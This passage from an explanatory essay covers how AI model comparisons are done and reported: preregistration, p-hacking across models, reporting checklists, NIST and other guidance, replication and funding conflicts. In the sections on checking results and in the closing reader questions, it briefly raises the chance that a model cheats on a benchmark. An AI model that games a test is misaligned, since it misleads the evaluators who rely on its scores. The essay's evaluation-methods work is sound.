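Gringras and Salahshoor list many departures from their plan in their audit of outdated models. For example, they had planned for an independent third reviewer to settle disagreements between two human coders, but an AI model did it under the direction of one of the coders. They report that 52.5% of abstracts made claims about AI in general, and that this figure would have been 50.2% or 58.6% if they had relied on one coder or the other.

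Another, more awkward entry concerns their promise to stop if the coders' agreement on which model each paper mainly tested fell below 0.80. Agreement was actually 0.681, but their check at the time gave 0.896, so they continued. Without a registered rule, readers wouldn't have known that the study should have stopped. Starace's record of departures was similarly useful because it let readers recalculate the gap between Opus and GPT-5.5.

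Some researchers penalize any deviation from their preregistered plan. Under the preregistration for the fourth study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), one recorded deviation would turn every claim into "descriptive only". When a deviation occurred, the paper gave no verdict on that study's claims. This rule makes it hard to explain away a deviation, but it penalizes trivial deviations as heavily as serious ones. For most comparisons, it seems better to report the result with and without the deviation and weaken only the claims it could affect.

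### What preregistration can't prevent

A researcher can run the whole experiment privately, find the settings that give the desired result, and then preregister them as the plan. Vaccaro's template therefore includes the pilot history, such as how many prompts and models the team tried. Researchers still have to report this history honestly, but a false statement on the record is riskier than leaving the pilots out.

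*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register their full procedure and the rules for which models qualify, then run the procedure on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, where the true figure was presumably zero. The other was whether people ate fewer calories on the second of two days, which happened about half the time. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models and counted a false finding whenever the result was at least 3 points too high. On the next model released, the false finding disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the peer review question and 32 of 44 for the calorie question. In the preregistered part of the study, it disappeared in 6 of 7.

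These figures probably overstate the benefit of using a new model. With only 100 pairs of food diaries, a result would cross the 3-point threshold by chance about 31% of the time. If the measurements were independent, about 69% of false findings would therefore disappear on any second test, close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues found. This comparison is rough because the models all judged the same diaries, but it suggests that much of the protection comes from measuring again, which a researcher could also do with fresh tasks.

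An outside evaluator could still use the method by registering a comparison between A and the developer's next coding model before that model's release. The developer can't, because it tests B throughout training, but it could ask someone else to choose the final tasks after freezing B.

Preregistration can't fix a leaked benchmark or a test that measures the wrong ability. A team could also register several plans privately and publish only the one that worked, so it helps if registrations become public whatever the results.

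### What the reporting standards require

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist called VERSIO-AI for papers that test language models. Its 13 items fall into four groups:

- the exact model version, the provider and means of access, and the dates of the test
- the model's tier within its family and why the researchers chose it, whether the claim concerns the frontier or something narrower, and what the model is compared with
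- the reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, scaffold and prompting strategy
- the sampling settings and number of runs, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence

They suggest that journals reject without review any paper that omits the model version, the scope of the claim or the reasoning mode. Reporting all three would take about two sentences. A separate specification for the same checklist bases rejection on the model version and test date instead, and they haven't yet reconciled the two rules.

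VERSIO-AI would make many weak comparisons easier to spot. But none of its 13 items covers how much effort went into tuning each model, so a team could complete the list and still compare a carefully tuned new model with a barely tuned old one.

The US standards institute NIST released draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats comparability as a principle of test design. The draft also covers statistical uncertainty and qualified claims, suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for each item, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

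Princeton University's main criticism is that the draft concentrates on accuracy and has too little on reliability. One agent might solve the same 70 of 100 tasks every time, while another has a 70% chance of solving each task. Both average 70%, but a user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent. In more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, the Princeton researchers found that accuracy had risen steadily while overall reliability had barely improved. A developer that claims one agent is more dependable than another therefore needs to run each task repeatedly, not just report a higher average.

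The NAAIMES guidance builds on NIST's draft and is more specific about comparisons. Under it, evaluators should always use the same scoring rules and graders for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and discarded, which makes it easier to see whether one model got more help. However, the guidance leaves the problems specific to testing agents to other documents, and those problems matter most for a coding model.

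*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls for a suitable baseline, a stated type of analysis, a pilot study and precautions against leaked data. AISI's researchers share positive and negative results with one another in a standard format so that they don't repeat failed experiments. AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If the coding developer elicits only B that carefully, the effect of elicitation could be mistaken for a generation of progress.

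Shared file formats make reporting easier to automate. Every Eval Ever is a standard format for results that has fields for who ran the test and settings such as the prompt, randomness and length limit. It can import records from common testing tools. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined this format with information about models and benchmarks to examine about 102,000 reported results.

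An analysis of a database of AI benchmark scores found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had reported the same result, the fields for these settings were empty for the developers and 16.6% complete for the outsiders. Some of the missing details may have been published in papers or system cards but never added to the database. Even so, readers who compare its scores can't check there whether the test conditions matched.

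### Do checklists change what people do?

De Wynter's review concluded that conference checklists had curbed some of the problems it examined, but that the field can't rely on checklists alone. Some of the improvement may also have other causes, since conferences that introduce checklists may differ in other ways, such as having stricter reviewers.

Voluntary forms have done less well. Reuel and colleagues report that researchers have not widely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand, so their own system extracts most of its information automatically. Nobody has shown that VERSIO-AI makes published gaps more accurate. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028, but they acknowledge that an improvement would not be evidence that the checklist caused it.

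### Who should check the result

Readers often need a paper's code and data to find errors in its comparison. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, re-examined prominent studies in which complex machine-learning models appeared to predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. In four papers, information had leaked into the models' training or inputs. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression. They needed the code and data to find the errors because none was visible in the papers.

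Independent runs are the most direct check on a developer's claim, but they are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. An outsider can choose a bad hosting provider or elicit the model poorly, so these differences don't show who was right.

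NAAIMES advises outside evaluators to compare a small trial run with published scores and investigate large discrepancies. Evaluators need to investigate unexpectedly high scores as carefully as low ones, or they will bias their results towards the developer's.

When only the developer can run a model, the benchmark team can check the transcripts and scores, as ExploitBench did for Anthropic's runs. This can expose cheating and wrong grades, but it can't reveal runs the developer never submitted unless the developer agreed in advance how many it would make.

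Private test sets protect against leaked answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that withholds test data from models before evaluation, starting with models that handle both images and text. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions. OpenAI could document the bad tests in SWE-bench Verified because it could inspect them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the questions secret while the test is in use, let a few independent reviewers examine them, and publish them when the test is retired.

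Parties who disagree can also design a study together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. Before testing models on security flaws, AISLE and Semgrep could have agreed on a scanner, a set of flaws and a definition of success, and each could have written down what result would change its position. Such studies are slow and require both sides to be willing. They are most useful when people disagree about what counts as a fair test, because another one-sided experiment would not settle that disagreement.

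For the coding developer, I would start with an independent run on private tasks and add a joint study only if a rival seriously disputes the result.

### Cost, access, funding and speed

The 750-task comparison takes 3,000 attempts, one per task for each model in each setup. That would cost $6,000 at $2 an attempt, or about $350,000 at the average prices of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 on ExploitBench. NAAIMES says it is still unclear which practices evaluators with little money should put first. Matching the settings, reporting every run and publishing each task's result are sensible places to start, because they cost very little compared with the runs. A small team can also make a narrower claim and show the wide interval.

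Access is a harder problem, because outsiders can't test a model that a company hasn't released, and academics may not be able to afford the best public ones. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research funders pay for access to models and require researchers to disclose their settings in return. Otherwise, a few rich laboratories with close ties to the industry could do most of the informative testing.

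Those ties matter even when the testers are honest. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, and many evaluators depend on companies for early access. Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. A contract that fixes the payment in advance and lets the evaluator publish whatever it finds would do more to reduce it.

Results can also be out of date by the time they arrive. During the period that Thomas and colleagues studied, someone who registered a plan on a random day would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next qualifying model from four leading companies, and a careful comparison can take much longer. But a finished protocol is reusable, so B's developer can test B's successor on the same tasks with a fraction of the original effort, as long as those tasks haven't leaked. Keeping A available makes this easier, because its saved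 answers can be graded again, but testing it with a new scaffold requires running it again.

### Questions for a reader of a gap claim

- Which exact versions did the evaluator compare, and can customers use them?
- Did both models have the same tools, budget and number of attempts, and similar effort spent on tuning?
- Did the older model's score come from the same test or from an earlier publication?
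- How many versions, settings and benchmarks did the team try, and where are the other results?
- Could either model have seen the answers or cheated, and did anyone read the logs?
- How wide is the interval around the gap itself?
- Would another reasonable scoring rule or scaffold make the gap much smaller?
- Has anyone without a stake in the result repeated it?
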